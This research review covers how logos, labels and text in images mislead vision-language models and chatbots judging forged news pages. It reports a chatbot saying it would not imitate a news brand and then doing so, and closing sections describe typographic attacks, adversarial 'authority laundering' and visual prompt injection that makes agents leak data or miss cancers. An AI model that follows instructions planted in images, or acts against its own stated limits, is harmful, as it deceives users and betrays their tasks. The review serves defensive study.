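The label "Reference Image" clearly misled only LLaVA-1.5-13B, an old model. It raised the average score in 21 of 40 combinations of model and category. Even that count overstates the label's effect, because Hwang and colleagues tried five positions for the words in each case and reported the most effective one. If the label had only added noise, the best of the five would usually have scored above the original. GPT-4o's scores fell in all five categories, which suggests that the label lowered them, probably because nobody had asked for words in the picture and so they counted as a flaw.

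The percentages also make small changes look large because most of the original scores were low. GPT-4.1's 6.0% increase was a rise from 1.17 to 1.24, and LLaVA's 36.6% increase was a rise from 1.11 to 1.51.

Writing the full instruction on the picture raised the average score for every model in every category. The instruction describes exactly what the judge checks for, which the label "Reference Image" does not.

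Evidence about page layout is thinner and comes mainly from Liao and Cao. In CueTrust, layout outweighed sourcing in only one of the seven models. Liao and Cao also compared a vision-language model's answers about page images with a language model's answers about the text alone, and estimated that a social media layout lowered credibility by 2.2 in log-odds. Because the comparison used two different models, the layout may not account for the whole gap. *Dressed in Authority* (2026) reports that official-looking pages also make models refuse harmful requests less often.

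### Why the findings differ

An official answer key had a large effect on Dessai's models, while a named expert had almost none on the models in CueTrust. This is most likely because the two labels supported different things. The key supported an answer that the model could give. The expert vouched for facts in an article, but the model had to decide whether the page was a credible news source, which the expert hadn't addressed.

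Research on explanations supports this reading. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 vision-language models to accept or reject answers to questions about images. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they came without an explanation, and 29.7% when the same answers came with a plausible one. A generic explanation, with no details specific to the answer, slightly raised the rejection rate.

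The explanations also reduced the rejection of correct answers, from 23.3% to 12.6%. Cai and colleagues separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers, d′, from its threshold for accepting them, c:

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

Here W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and R is the share of right answers that it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With the average figures above, d′ barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.61, so the models became no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But c falls from −0.46 to −0.84, which means they became more willing to accept any answer.

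Authority seems to matter most when it supports an answer that the model could give. A specific answer isn't enough by itself, since Dessai's neutral card also contained a complete answer and few models adopted it. "Overall Pick" fits this pattern because it recommends a choice that the agent has to make. The strong effect of an outlet's name in CueTrust fits too, since the name bears directly on whether the source is credible.

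Ambiguity probably contributes as well. The official key shifted log-odds by 1.76, which would raise an answer's probability from 50% to 85%, but from 0.1% to only 0.6%. An experimenter who counts answers will therefore see large effects when the model is undecided and almost none when it is already confident, even if the label shifts the log-odds equally in both cases. This can't explain the expert's weak effect in CueTrust, because Liao and Cao measured log-odds directly.

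The conflict over layout may be smaller than it looks, because the CueTrust index compares each cue with the sourcing, which had a strong effect. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the sourcing shifted the log-odds by about 3.25. If that also held in the layout test, an index of 0.28 means that the layout shifted them by about 0.9. That is as much as the teacher's review in Dessai's experiment and slightly more than "Overall Pick" for GPT-4.1. The expert's index of 0.10 would mean a shift of only about 0.3. These comparisons are rough, since log-odds vary between models and with the wording of the question, but they suggest that a cue can have less effect than good sourcing and still change a close decision.

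The studies also used different models. Liao and Cao tested open models with up to 14 billion parameters, while Dessai tested commercial ones, as did Allouah and colleagues. To separate the effects of model and task, researchers could add a card answering the credibility question to Liao and Cao's news pages and vary its heading as Dessai did. If the heading "official assessment" shifted the same models' answers much more than the quoted expert had, the difference would lie in what the label endorses. Otherwise, the choice of models would be the more likely explanation.

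## How well do chatbots judge branded images that users ask about?

People now ask chatbots whether screenshots of front pages and posts are real. Fact-checkers have repeatedly caught chatbots giving wrong answers, but their tests don't show how often a logo caused the mistake. Popular image generators will copy a real newspaper's look on request, so a familiar front page is weaker evidence that an image is genuine than it used to be.

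### Forged news pages on request

In December 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether ChatGPT's new image generator would forge the front pages of real newspapers. The generator readily produced pages with false stories about European leaders, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*. *Klingbeil und Epstein* (Wannenmacher, 2026) shows two of the forgeries, one imitating the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the other *The Wall Street Journal*. Both carry the false story that the German politician Lars Klingbeil visited Jeffrey Epstein's island.

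These two front pages came from the same image generator, so the second adds no evidence to the first. They still look like independent confirmation because they show two newspapers with the same story. In the experiments described earlier, that appearance made Llama 3.2 far more likely to accept copied reports.

CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, had run a broader test in August. Schäfer, in *ChatGPT erstellt echt aussehende Falschmeldungen am einfachsten*, describes how its reporters asked four chatbots for graphics and posts that looked like the work of real news organisations. They concentrated on *Tagesschau* because they had already found forgeries of it on social networks. They used eight false claims, including the German chancellor's resignation, a Russian declaration of war and election fraud. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*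 gives these results:

| Chatbot | What it produced | Visible AI label |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Almost all the fakes, and the most convincing ones | No |
| Gemini | Fakes on request, but with visible flaws such as text errors | No |
| Copilot | Content in the style of *Tagesschau* | Always |
| Meta AI | One item, without the specific false claim | No |

In one run, ChatGPT drew a computer desktop with a browser window around a fake *Tagesschau* article and said this made the screenshot look even more realistic. The window is itself a format cue because it suggests that somebody had the page open on the real site. In another run, ChatGPT said it couldn't present an unsupported claim as fact in the style of a real news brand, then produced the graphic anyway.

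ChatGPT's safeguards also depended on the brand. It imitated *Tagesschau*, the tabloid *Bild* and CORRECTIV itself, but not *The New York Times* or the BBC. Gemini imitated both the *Times* and the BBC. OpenAI told CORRECTIV that it keeps improving its safeguards and that deceiving people is against its policies, but it didn't explain why they varied by brand. The *Wall Street Journal* page from December shows that ChatGPT's safeguards don't cover every well-known American newspaper.

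CORRECTIV cautions that other prompts or outlets could give different results, so its test isn't a general ranking of the chatbots. Sommerhalder (2026), in *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT*, reports a similar test with Swiss outlets in which ChatGPT also had the weakest safeguards.

Other NewsGuard tests measured how easily image generators illustrate false claims in general. In October 2026, OpenAI's new generator produced images that spread falsehoods about candidates in the American midterm elections in 80% of cases, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*. A year earlier, Google's Nano Banana Pro produced images for all 30 false claims that Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) tried in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*. Both results show how often a generator complied with a request for a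 false image, not how often it succeeded in copying a newspaper's logo or layout.

### Forgeries in circulation

A logo's value as evidence depends on how many of the fakes people encounter include a logo, but a generator test measures only what a forger could make.

Forgers imitate news brands. In late July 2026, a fake *Tagesschau* report alleging that Russia was connected to an attack on Berlin's Pride parade spread on four social networks, including TikTok and Instagram. Notebookcheck reports that the forgers apparently used ChatGPT, and that another fake *Tagesschau* item, about an alleged threat by Benjamin Netanyahu, had surfaced two weeks earlier. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Charlie Hebdo Cover On French Protests* (2026) documents a fake cover of the French magazine that went viral in October.

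Some forgeries belong to organised campaigns. A Deutsche Welle fact check, *Russian disinformation targets German elections* (2026), describes dozens of fake posts that circulated before four German elections and were meant to discredit candidates and portray the country as divided. It discusses Operation Matryoshka, a campaign that uses faked media content to manipulate public opinion.

NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian imitation of trusted news brands grew 850% in one year, to 9.5 times as many cases. The growth rate doesn't show how many cases there were, since a rise from 2 to 19 would also be 850%, or what share of all fakes carry a real outlet's branding.

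### The visible AI label as a cue

Copilot's small "AI-Generated" label is a visual authority cue that warns readers instead of reassuring them. The label can be strong evidence that an image is AI-generated, but its absence is weak evidence that the image is not, since three of the four chatbots in CORRECTIV's test added no such label and a forger can crop one out.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a quarter of fakes carry a label and no genuine items do. The absence of a label then multiplies the odds that an item is genuine by 1 / 0.75, or 1.33, which raises a 50% chance to 57%. If forgers crop most of the labels and only one fake in twenty still has one, the chance rises only to 51%. A chatbot that treated a missing label as a sign of authenticity would give it much more weight than these numbers justify.

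A label can also mislead when it is present. Anyone can add "AI-generated" to a genuine photograph to discredit it, just as anyone can add a tick to a picture of a post. Even a correct label describes only how the picture was made, not whether the article around it is true. Notebookcheck illustrated its report on the CORRECTIV test with a picture labelled as made by ChatGPT's image generator. A model that rejected every page with such a label would reject this report even though it is accurate.

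### Asking a chatbot to check

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects including AI-generated images, wars and royal fall-outs. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims. A published correction didn't ensure a correct answer, since a chatbot also has to find the correction, recognise that it concerns the same image and give it enough weight.

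Journalists had noticed similar failures earlier. In *AI's blind spot*, Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) reported that internet users increasingly asked chatbots to verify images in real time, and that the chatbots often failed, even at detecting fakes they had generated themselves.

These field tests matter because they use the sort of material that people really ask about. They show that errors occur in use, but they can't show that a logo caused one. Full Fact's analysis covered false claims and AI-generated images in general, so its failures can't simply count as failures over news branding. Even if a chatbot accepted a forged front page, several other explanations would remain:

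- The story might sound plausible without the masthead.
- The chatbot might have searched the web and found other copies of the same falsehood.
- It might have failed to open the image, and judged only the user's description of it.
- The user's question might have suggested the answer.

To isolate the logo's effect, a tester would ask the same chatbot about two images that differ only in the logo, for example the same false story under a real newspaper's masthead and under an invented one. The tester would also have to keep the wording, the search settings and the way of supplying the image the same. The masthead experiments made this comparison with smaller open models, but their questions were about the source's credibility, and the models couldn't search.

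Fact-checkers also tend to choose false items, and a test of only fakes can't show how often a chatbot would wrongly flag genuine front pages as fake. SynCred-Bench, the collection of generated images described earlier, has the same limitation.

### What a picture adds to a false story

Controlled studies avoid some of these problems, although the two closest to this use didn't vary logos. For *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2025) took 500 news items from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, half true and half false. They showed each item to four models as a social media post, with and without its picture, and the models rated how likely a user would be to reshare it on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the picture increased resharing by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news.

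The text named the source of the item in both versions, so the models didn't need the picture to learn where the claim came from. In one example, the text attributed a claim about drug tests for American federal workers to a post on the social network Threads. Some of the pictures may have contained logos or official-looking designs, but Plebe and colleagues didn't separate those from other pictures. They did check whether having people as the main subject mattered, and found no measurable effect.

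It isn't clear whether pictures made the models more likely to judge the false stories true. Plebe and colleagues asked the models what a described user would do, because models often refused to take on unpleasant personalities or engage with controversial news when asked directly. A model that has learned that people share posts with pictures more often could give these answers even while judging the story false. Describing the user as narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic increased the predicted resharing of false news, and describing the user as Republican made the models less sensitive to whether an item was true.

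The instructions may have contributed too. When there was a picture, the prompt asked for elements in it that supported the message. Asking for elements that supported or contradicted the message would be fairer. Because the model had to look for support, it could treat a picture that was merely related to the story as support.

The effect appeared in all four models and was largest in GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-VL and smallest in Claude 3 Haiku. All four are now old. The study is good evidence that a picture could change their answers about sharing, but only indirect evidence about what a current chatbot would say when a user asks whether a front page is real.

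### Finding the misleading part

A second study, *Seeing Through Deception* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), asked models directly whether news items were misleading. The researchers built a benchmark, DeceptionDecoded, from 2,000 real news items, each with a picture, a caption and a trustworthy article. They used AI to change either the picture or the caption, producing 12,000 items. Some changes distorted the story slightly or severely, while others preserved its meaning.

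The faithful versions included reconstructed pictures, so a model couldn't succeed just by spotting generated images. It had to judge whether the picture gave a false impression of the event. The benchmark also tested "misleading source attribution", which means deciding whether the picture or the caption was misleading, not identifying the publisher.

Wu and colleagues tested 14 models with two kinds of prompt. These are results for items with changed pictures, using the prompt that focused on consistency:

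| Model | Slight distortion noticed | Severe distortion noticed | Severe distortion traced to the picture | Faithful version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 73.9% | 51.9% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.3% | 71.1% | 50.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 69.3% | 66.2% | 78.0% |
| o4-mini | 46.3% | 66.5% | 50.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 28.8% | 42.2% | 38.8% | 88.6% |
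| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Changed captions were easier to detect. Gemini noticed 93.0% of the severe distortions in captions, about 19 percentage points more than in pictures. Some picture labels are debatable, though. Three graduate students compared a sample of the items with the originals, and their combined judgment matched the labels for 99.2% of the changed captions but only 89.2% of the changed pictures.

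Gemini, Claude and o4-mini often detected a problem but attributed it to the caption when the picture was distorted. GPT-4o rarely did this. The error could be particularly harmful with a forged front page, because a chatbot that rejected the caption but accepted the page would leave the forgery looking authentic.

In the table, Gemini accepted 80.3% of the faithful versions and 26.1% of the severely distorted ones, so its acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 80.3 / 26.1, or about 3.1. If a picture had an even chance of being faithful beforehand, Gemini's acceptance raises that chance to 75%. For slight distortions, the ratio is only 1.7 and the chance rises to 63%. These figures apply to 2025 models on an artificial collection, but the same calculation would work for any chatbot tested on both faithful and misleading items.

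Qwen2.5-VL-7B called every item faithful, so its acceptance has a ratio of 1 and carries no information. The same model sharply separated newspapers by reputation in the masthead test, but it evidently could not detect misleading news in this test. This is another reason not to use a model's ratings of sources as a measure of how well it detects misleading news.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the prompt focused on what an item implied, o4-mini detected 41.8% of the severe picture distortions, down from 66.5%, but accepted 91.6% of the faithful versions, up from 78.7%. Its ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, barely changed, from about 1.22 to 1.17. The second prompt mainly made the model less likely to call anything misleading. A field test that contained only fakes would have made this look like a large drop in ability.

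Wu and colleagues conclude that models often rely on the match between picture and text, a polished style, and apparent signs of authenticity. That fits the idea that professional news branding could mislead them. But DeceptionDecoded can't show how much a logo would have added, because every item had a professional tone and the changes concerned what the picture or caption conveyed, not whose logo it carried.

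### The chatbot's answer as a cue

A chatbot's verdict can itself become a mark of authority when people pass it on. *ChatGPT als Kronzeuge* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes people who circulate chatbot answers as proof of conspiracy theories, sometimes after asking leading questions. *Fake-Schlagzeilen auf X machen Grok zum Teil der Täuschung* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes X users who connect forged headlines with real historical cases. When Grok, the platform's chatbot, replies, the false connection can look independently confirmed. Even an accurate reply about the real case could seem to vouch for the headline.

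An attacker can also exploit a chatbot's reputation. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) calls this "AI authority laundering". The attacker supplies an image that looks ordinary to people but that the model perceives as something else. The model answers honestly about what it perceives, and the user takes its confident answer as an assessment of the picture they see. Looking at the picture again won't reveal the problem. The attack works only if people trust the model, so a better reputation for honesty makes it more useful to the attacker. The chatbot's own name lends authority to the false claim, so the image doesn't need a logo. In tests on six commercial models, attacks that made a model misidentify people or miss prohibited content succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time.

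## Why can words and logos override what a picture shows?

An attacker can make a model misperceive an image with only a visible handwritten word, because some image encoders turn a thing and its written name into similar internal values. Logos can mislead a model in a related way, because they appear online beside the names, products and subjects that people associate with them. The word or logo doesn't have to look official for this to happen, and the best-known examples use sticky notes.

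### A note on an apple

In 2021, OpenAI researchers showed CLIP an apple with a handwritten note that read "iPod". CLIP classified it as an iPod, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. OpenAI's announcement, *Multimodal neurons*, introduced the name "typographic attack" for placing text in an image to make a model misjudge what the image shows.

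*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect by printing words on photographs. For one picture of a dog, CLIP's top answer was "chihuahua", at 17.5%. With the word "pizza" printed on it eight times, "pizza" rose to 83.7% and "chihuahua" fell to 1.5%. In a test on 1,000 photographs, the word "trash" made CLIP answer "waste container" 95.4% of the time, although the letters changed less than 8% of the pixels. The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so a typical word would probably succeed less often.

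Some of the effective words didn't name the object. "Meow" produced the answer "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time, and dollar signs produced "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time. Goh and colleagues attribute this to "multimodal neurons", single units in the network that respond to one subject in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. A high value in that neuron doesn't distinguish a piggy bank from a dollar sign.

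People have a milder version of this problem, called the Stroop effect. They take longer to name the colour a word is printed in when the word names a different colour. CLIP can't slow down to compensate, and Goh and colleagues found that it made many errors on pictures of such words.

### How a word wins the comparison

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a list of captions and choosing the one with the highest similarity. Goh and colleagues treat each score as roughly a sum of contributions from many neurons, so a written word can add to the score of a wrong caption while the object goes on supporting the right one. Here is an example with invented similarities:

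| Caption | Apple alone | Added by the note | Apple with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of an apple" | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| "A photo of an iPod" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

To turn similarities into probabilities, CLIP divides each by the constant τ from its training and takes the exponential. If τ is 0.01, the apple alone has a lead of 0.07 / 0.01 = 7 in log-odds, which gives "apple" a probability of 99.9%. With the note, "iPod" leads by 3:

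P(iPod) = 1 / (1 + e^−3) ≈ 95%

In this example, CLIP still detects the apple and the score for "apple" hasn't changed, but the word supplies more evidence for "iPod" than the fruit does for "apple". Real scores aren't simple sums, because CLIP also rescales each image's vector to a fixed length.

The result also depends on the list of captions. If the list included "an apple with a note that says iPod", that caption would score 0.33 because it matches both the fruit and the word. It would get 95% of the probability, and CLIP would be right. A typographic attack can therefore succeed even when the encoder has captured everything in the picture, because none of the available captions describes both the object and its label.

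CLIP learned to give so much weight to words in pictures because web captions often repeat them, as Lin and colleagues showed. Captions often name brands too, so an encoder that recognises the logo on a shoe can match picture and caption without learning much about the shoe. Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond to particular brands, much like those that respond to particular people.

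### Sticky notes and 99 models

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest collection of real typographic attacks. Nine people photographed objects next to sticky notes, each with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers also made a copy of each photograph and painted over the word in the colour of the note. The note is in the same place in both versions, so any difference in accuracy must come from the writing.

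Researchers tested 99 CLIP-type models, which had to choose between the name of a pictured object and the word on a handwritten note. The handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. When the researchers used a computer font for the same words, the average drop was 36 points.

These losses are in percentage points, but the relative losses are almost the same because accuracy without the words was close to 100%. One model's accuracy fell from 98.45% to 74.68%, a loss of 23.8 percentage points, or 24.1% of its original accuracy.

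Westerhoff and colleagues also gave the same two options to chatbots and other vision-language models. The first row of this table shows the OpenAI image encoder that all three LLaVA models use:

| Model | Word painted over | Handwritten word | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 65.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
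| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

Random guessing would score 50%, so CLIP, at 33.9%, usually chose the word on the note. The LLaVA models did better with the same encoder, so the encoder's output must still have contained useful information about the object. The largest LLaVA model lost much less accuracy than the other two, which suggests that a stronger language model can partly make up for the encoder's weakness. These chatbots date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

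The training data also made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten copies of one encoder that the same team had trained on different collections of captioned images. Accuracy with the handwritten words ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. A copy trained on an unfiltered web collection scored 88.7%, but one trained only on the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches scored 71.2%. This fits the caption explanation, since CLIP rates pictures highly when their captions repeat the visible words. A filter based on CLIP can pass this weakness on to new models.

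A high score on this test doesn't necessarily mean better vision, because a model that reads badly is also hard to mislead with words. Of two similar encoders trained on the same data, the one with 32-pixel patches scored 74.7% and the one with 16-pixel patches scored 69.2%, perhaps because smaller patches preserve handwriting better and so make the words easier to read. The number of parameters had no clear effect across the 99 models.

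### Newer systems

CLIP is an old model, but developers still build it into new systems. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, simulated a household robot that used CLIP to identify objects, and put misleading labels in its surroundings. The labels made the robot go for the wrong object in 67.8% of 59 trials. The researchers had added CLIP to the robot's software themselves because its original object detector couldn't be misled by labels, so the result shows what can happen when a robot relies on CLIP and doesn't apply to household robots in general.

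Recent chatbots can also read a picture differently from a person. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 images in which sharply outlined words lay on top of softly shaded ones. People read the soft words correctly 96.3% of the time. None of the six recent models tested, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read them correctly more than 1% of the time, even when the prompt explained the two layers. Most of the models read the sharp words almost as well as people did.

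When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images until the sharp outlines disappeared, the models read the soft words at least 93.7% of the time. The sharp lettering had evidently kept them from reading the soft words beneath it. On a real document, a model might similarly read the printed text and miss a faint watermark behind it, although the experiment used only one style of lettering. It tested which words a model reads, so it doesn't show whether words still override objects in these models.

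### What models associate with logos

In *SLANT*, an early study of logos, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) pasted them onto pictures and checked how the models' answers changed. Adding an Adidas logo to the corner of a photograph led a model to label the person in it "greedy". The logo of an education programme for migrants made a model mistake a parking meter for a traffic light, apparently because of the logo's colours.

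Other logos made hateful memes pass as harmless. The researchers tested three moderation systems built on CLIP. As they added more logos, the accuracy of two systems fell towards 50%, the level of chance, and those two missed almost all of the hateful memes. The researchers saw no clear connection in meaning between these logos and harmlessness, so a person looking at the pictures would have had no reason to expect the effect.

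These logos had the strongest effects in a collection of about 87,000 images. The study therefore shows that false associations exist and can be severe, but an ordinary logo in the corner of a picture may have no such effect. Luck in choosing the logos can't explain the moderation results, because the researchers measured them on memes they hadn't used to choose the logos.

The same group's *Web Artifact Attacks*, the 2025 study that linked medical symbols with the answer "senior", covered more tasks and compared different kinds of mark. Qraitem and colleagues used photographs from five classification tasks: a person's gender, a person's age, whether someone is smiling, the model of an aircraft, and the country where a picture was taken. They tested three kinds of mark:

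- Text that doesn't spell out the wrong answer, such as a misspelling of it or a related word.
- Logos and other graphics that contain text.
- Graphics without any text.

Text was the most effective, with success rates of up to 90%, followed by graphics with text and then graphics without text. Even graphics without text changed many answers, so models can make this kind of mistake without reading a word. Combining text and graphics brought success rates close to 100% in some cases. Marks that the researchers had chosen for one model were also up to 90% effective on others. They transferred least well to models trained with a different objective from CLIP's. Training on more carefully filtered data helped only slightly.

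The masking check described earlier rules out that a mark worked only by hiding something important, such as a smile, but not that it confused the model generally. The gender and smiling tasks had only two possible answers, so any mistake counted as a success for the mark. Tasks with many possible answers, such as naming the country, give better evidence of a specific association. For example, red and white designs that resemble the Japanese flag pushed answers towards "Japan".

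The two studies aren't independent, since the same researchers drew about 87,000 logos and similar images from the same web collection for both. The results also come mostly from CLIP and models with similar encoders, and they don't show how often an ordinary logo misleads a leading chatbot.

### A fourth stripe

A logo's familiarity can also make a model miss changes to the logo itself. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered the logos of two shoe brands and three car brands, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the stripes or other parts, without naming the brand.

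All five models counted correctly on every unaltered picture. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17.57% accuracy for shoes and 0.44% for cars, whose logos were usually much smaller. The researchers ran similar tests on six other subjects, such as animals with an extra leg and flags with an extra star. Across all seven subjects, accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of the answers would have been right for the familiar version.

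That last figure slightly overstates the influence of memory, because a model could also simply miscount four stripes as three. Other results support the researchers' explanation more strongly. Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.14%, which suggests that familiar surroundings encourage the familiar answer, though an isolated object may also be easier to count. A simple classifier using the output of a small LLaVA model's image encoder could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95.3% of the time, but the complete model answered "four" for almost all of the five-legged ones.

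Vo and colleagues then printed the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each picture. All five models did worse, and average accuracy fell by another 4.49 percentage points, to 12.56%. This average covers all seven subjects, so it doesn't show how much printing the brand's name lowered accuracy on logos alone.

The researchers later added newer and smaller models:

| Model | All seven subjects | Altered logos |
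|---|---|---|
| Average of the first five | 17.05% | 6.13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.62% | 13.48% |
| Grok-4 | 17.71% | 7.84% |
| GPT-5 | 30.72% | 14.95% |

GPT-5 scored higher overall largely because it counted chess pieces correctly 84.7% of the time, but it still miscounted most of the altered logos. Grok-4 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, so these scores don't describe today's best models. The CounterCount results from 2026, described earlier, show a similar weakness on different pictures.

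Zooming in may prevent some of these mistakes. When o4-mini could crop and enlarge pictures, it did so for only 11% of the questions about logos. It answered 69% of those correctly, compared with 16% of all the logo questions. The model decided when to use the tools, so it may have used them on easier pictures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that it often answered from memory when it could have checked the picture.

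### Misperception, association and trust

A word or logo can lead a model to a wrong answer through three different errors:

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | The model misjudges what the picture shows | It calls an apple an iPod, or counts three stripes where there are four |
| False association | The model links a mark to a property for which it is no evidence | It calls a person greedy because of an Adidas logo |
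| Misplaced trust | The model believes a claim because of its apparent source | It accepts an invented story because the page carries a real newspaper's logo |

The experiments with sticky notes, pasted logos and altered stripes are good evidence that models misperceive images and make false associations, but they don't establish misplaced trust. The word "iPod" on a note has no authority, and nobody asked the models whether to believe it. CLIP only scores how well a caption fits a picture, so it doesn't assess whether a claim is true.

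A chance association from the training data is a more likely reason that the memes passed as harmless than trust in the logos, although this case looks the most like misplaced trust. If trust were the cause, the logos of respected organisations should have worked best, but the researchers found no such pattern in what the logos meant.

Trust depends partly on associations. A model that connects *The New York Times* with accuracy has also learned an association, but the newspaper's record gives it some support.

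A model that is good at one of these tasks can still fail at another. GPT-4o lost only 2.7 points to the sticky notes, but that doesn't show how it would treat a false story under a forged masthead. Better perception could even make misplaced trust more common, because a model has to recognise a logo before the publisher's reputation can affect its answer.

To isolate the effect of trust, an experimenter could first rule out misperception by asking a model to identify the claim and the logo on each page, and keeping only the pages where it gets both right. The experimenter could then put the same false claim under a newspaper's logo and under a shoe company's equally familiar logo, and ask the model whether the claim is true. If the model answered yes more often under the newspaper's logo, and the gap grew with the newspaper's reputation, trust in the apparent source would be the best explanation.

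## When does text in an image act as an instruction?

Text in an image acts as an instruction when a model follows it instead of treating it as part of the picture. Visual prompt injection is text or a pattern in an image that a model follows as an instruction even though the user didn't ask it to. Unlike misleading evidence, which affects a model's conclusions, an injection changes the model's task.

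Suppose someone photographs a restaurant receipt and asks a model to add the total to a list of expenses. The dishes come to €48, but the printed total is €84. At the bottom is an instruction for any AI model reading the receipt to reply with a poem about soup. A model that enters €84 is still doing the user's task, though with a false figure, whereas writing the poem would mean abandoning that task.

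The two errors need different remedies. The model can catch the false total by adding up the prices of the dishes, but the request for a poem makes no claim that could be true or false, so the model has to work out whose wishes it should follow.

Researchers don't always separate the two. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added false status captions to videos of operations, such as a report that a system had detected no bleeding. The captions contained no instructions, so they work like the false total on the receipt. When a caption stayed on screen throughout, accuracy across eight tasks still fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high.

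### Why models can't ignore all instructions in images

A model that never followed text in an image would be much less useful. Someone who uploads a form and asks for help filling it in wants the model to follow the form's instructions. An agent that operates a computer has to respond to buttons, error messages and sign-in pages. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues, a security team at Cisco, point out that agents benefit from following text in screenshots, and that attackers exploit the same ability.

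The user's request should determine which instructions in an image count. But the request and the image enter the same context, and nothing there reliably identifies who wrote each line in the image. Developers train models to give some sources priority over others, but a model still has to infer the source, for example that a line about soup came from a restaurant. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) expect no easy fix because the attacks rely on models following instructions, as they normally do.

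Some notices also combine a claim with an instruction. "Your session has expired, please sign in again" is a reasonable request if the session has expired. If it hasn't, an agent that signs in is following the instruction because it believes the false claim. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 test pages around ordinary-looking notices like this one for *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. The notices' buttons led somewhere harmful, but their visible text contained no obviously malicious instruction for a model to reject.

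### Experiments with readable text

Models will often follow an instruction in a picture if they can read it. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, added text to photographs telling GPT-4-turbo, an old OpenAI model, to output a set phrase instead of describing the scene. With large, bright lettering, twelve wordings succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. When the researchers blended the text into the background to make it hard for people to notice, the best version succeeded 64% of the time. Blending it in more thoroughly also made it harder for the model to read, and success fell to 10% or less.

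The researchers sent each photograph without a request, so the text in the picture was the only instruction the model received. Someone who sends only a photo of a note may well want the model to do what the note says. These figures therefore don't show that the text can override a user.

Clusmann and colleagues asked four models from 2024 to describe medical images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, and added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. GPT-4o missed the cancer in 22% of its answers without the added instruction and in 89% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 17% to 57%. The researchers reported increases of 33 to 67 percentage points across the four models.

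The increase understates the instruction's effect on GPT-4o. The model detected the cancer in 78% of its answers without the instruction, so a 67-point drop means the instruction suppressed about 86% of those detections. The results combine instructions in images with some that the researchers typed into the prompt, so they don't measure visual injection alone.

Agents raise the stakes because they can act on an instruction. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, made 306 test cases from imitations of five online services. Each page displayed an instruction to do something that the user hadn't asked for, such as leaking private data or changing files. Some agents worked from screenshots and could control a whole computer, while others worked only in a browser and also received the page's code. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed the attacker's task in each role:

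| Imitated service | Computer agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100% |
| Booking.com | 36.7% | 98.3% |
| BBC News | 16.7% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 16.7% |
| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% |

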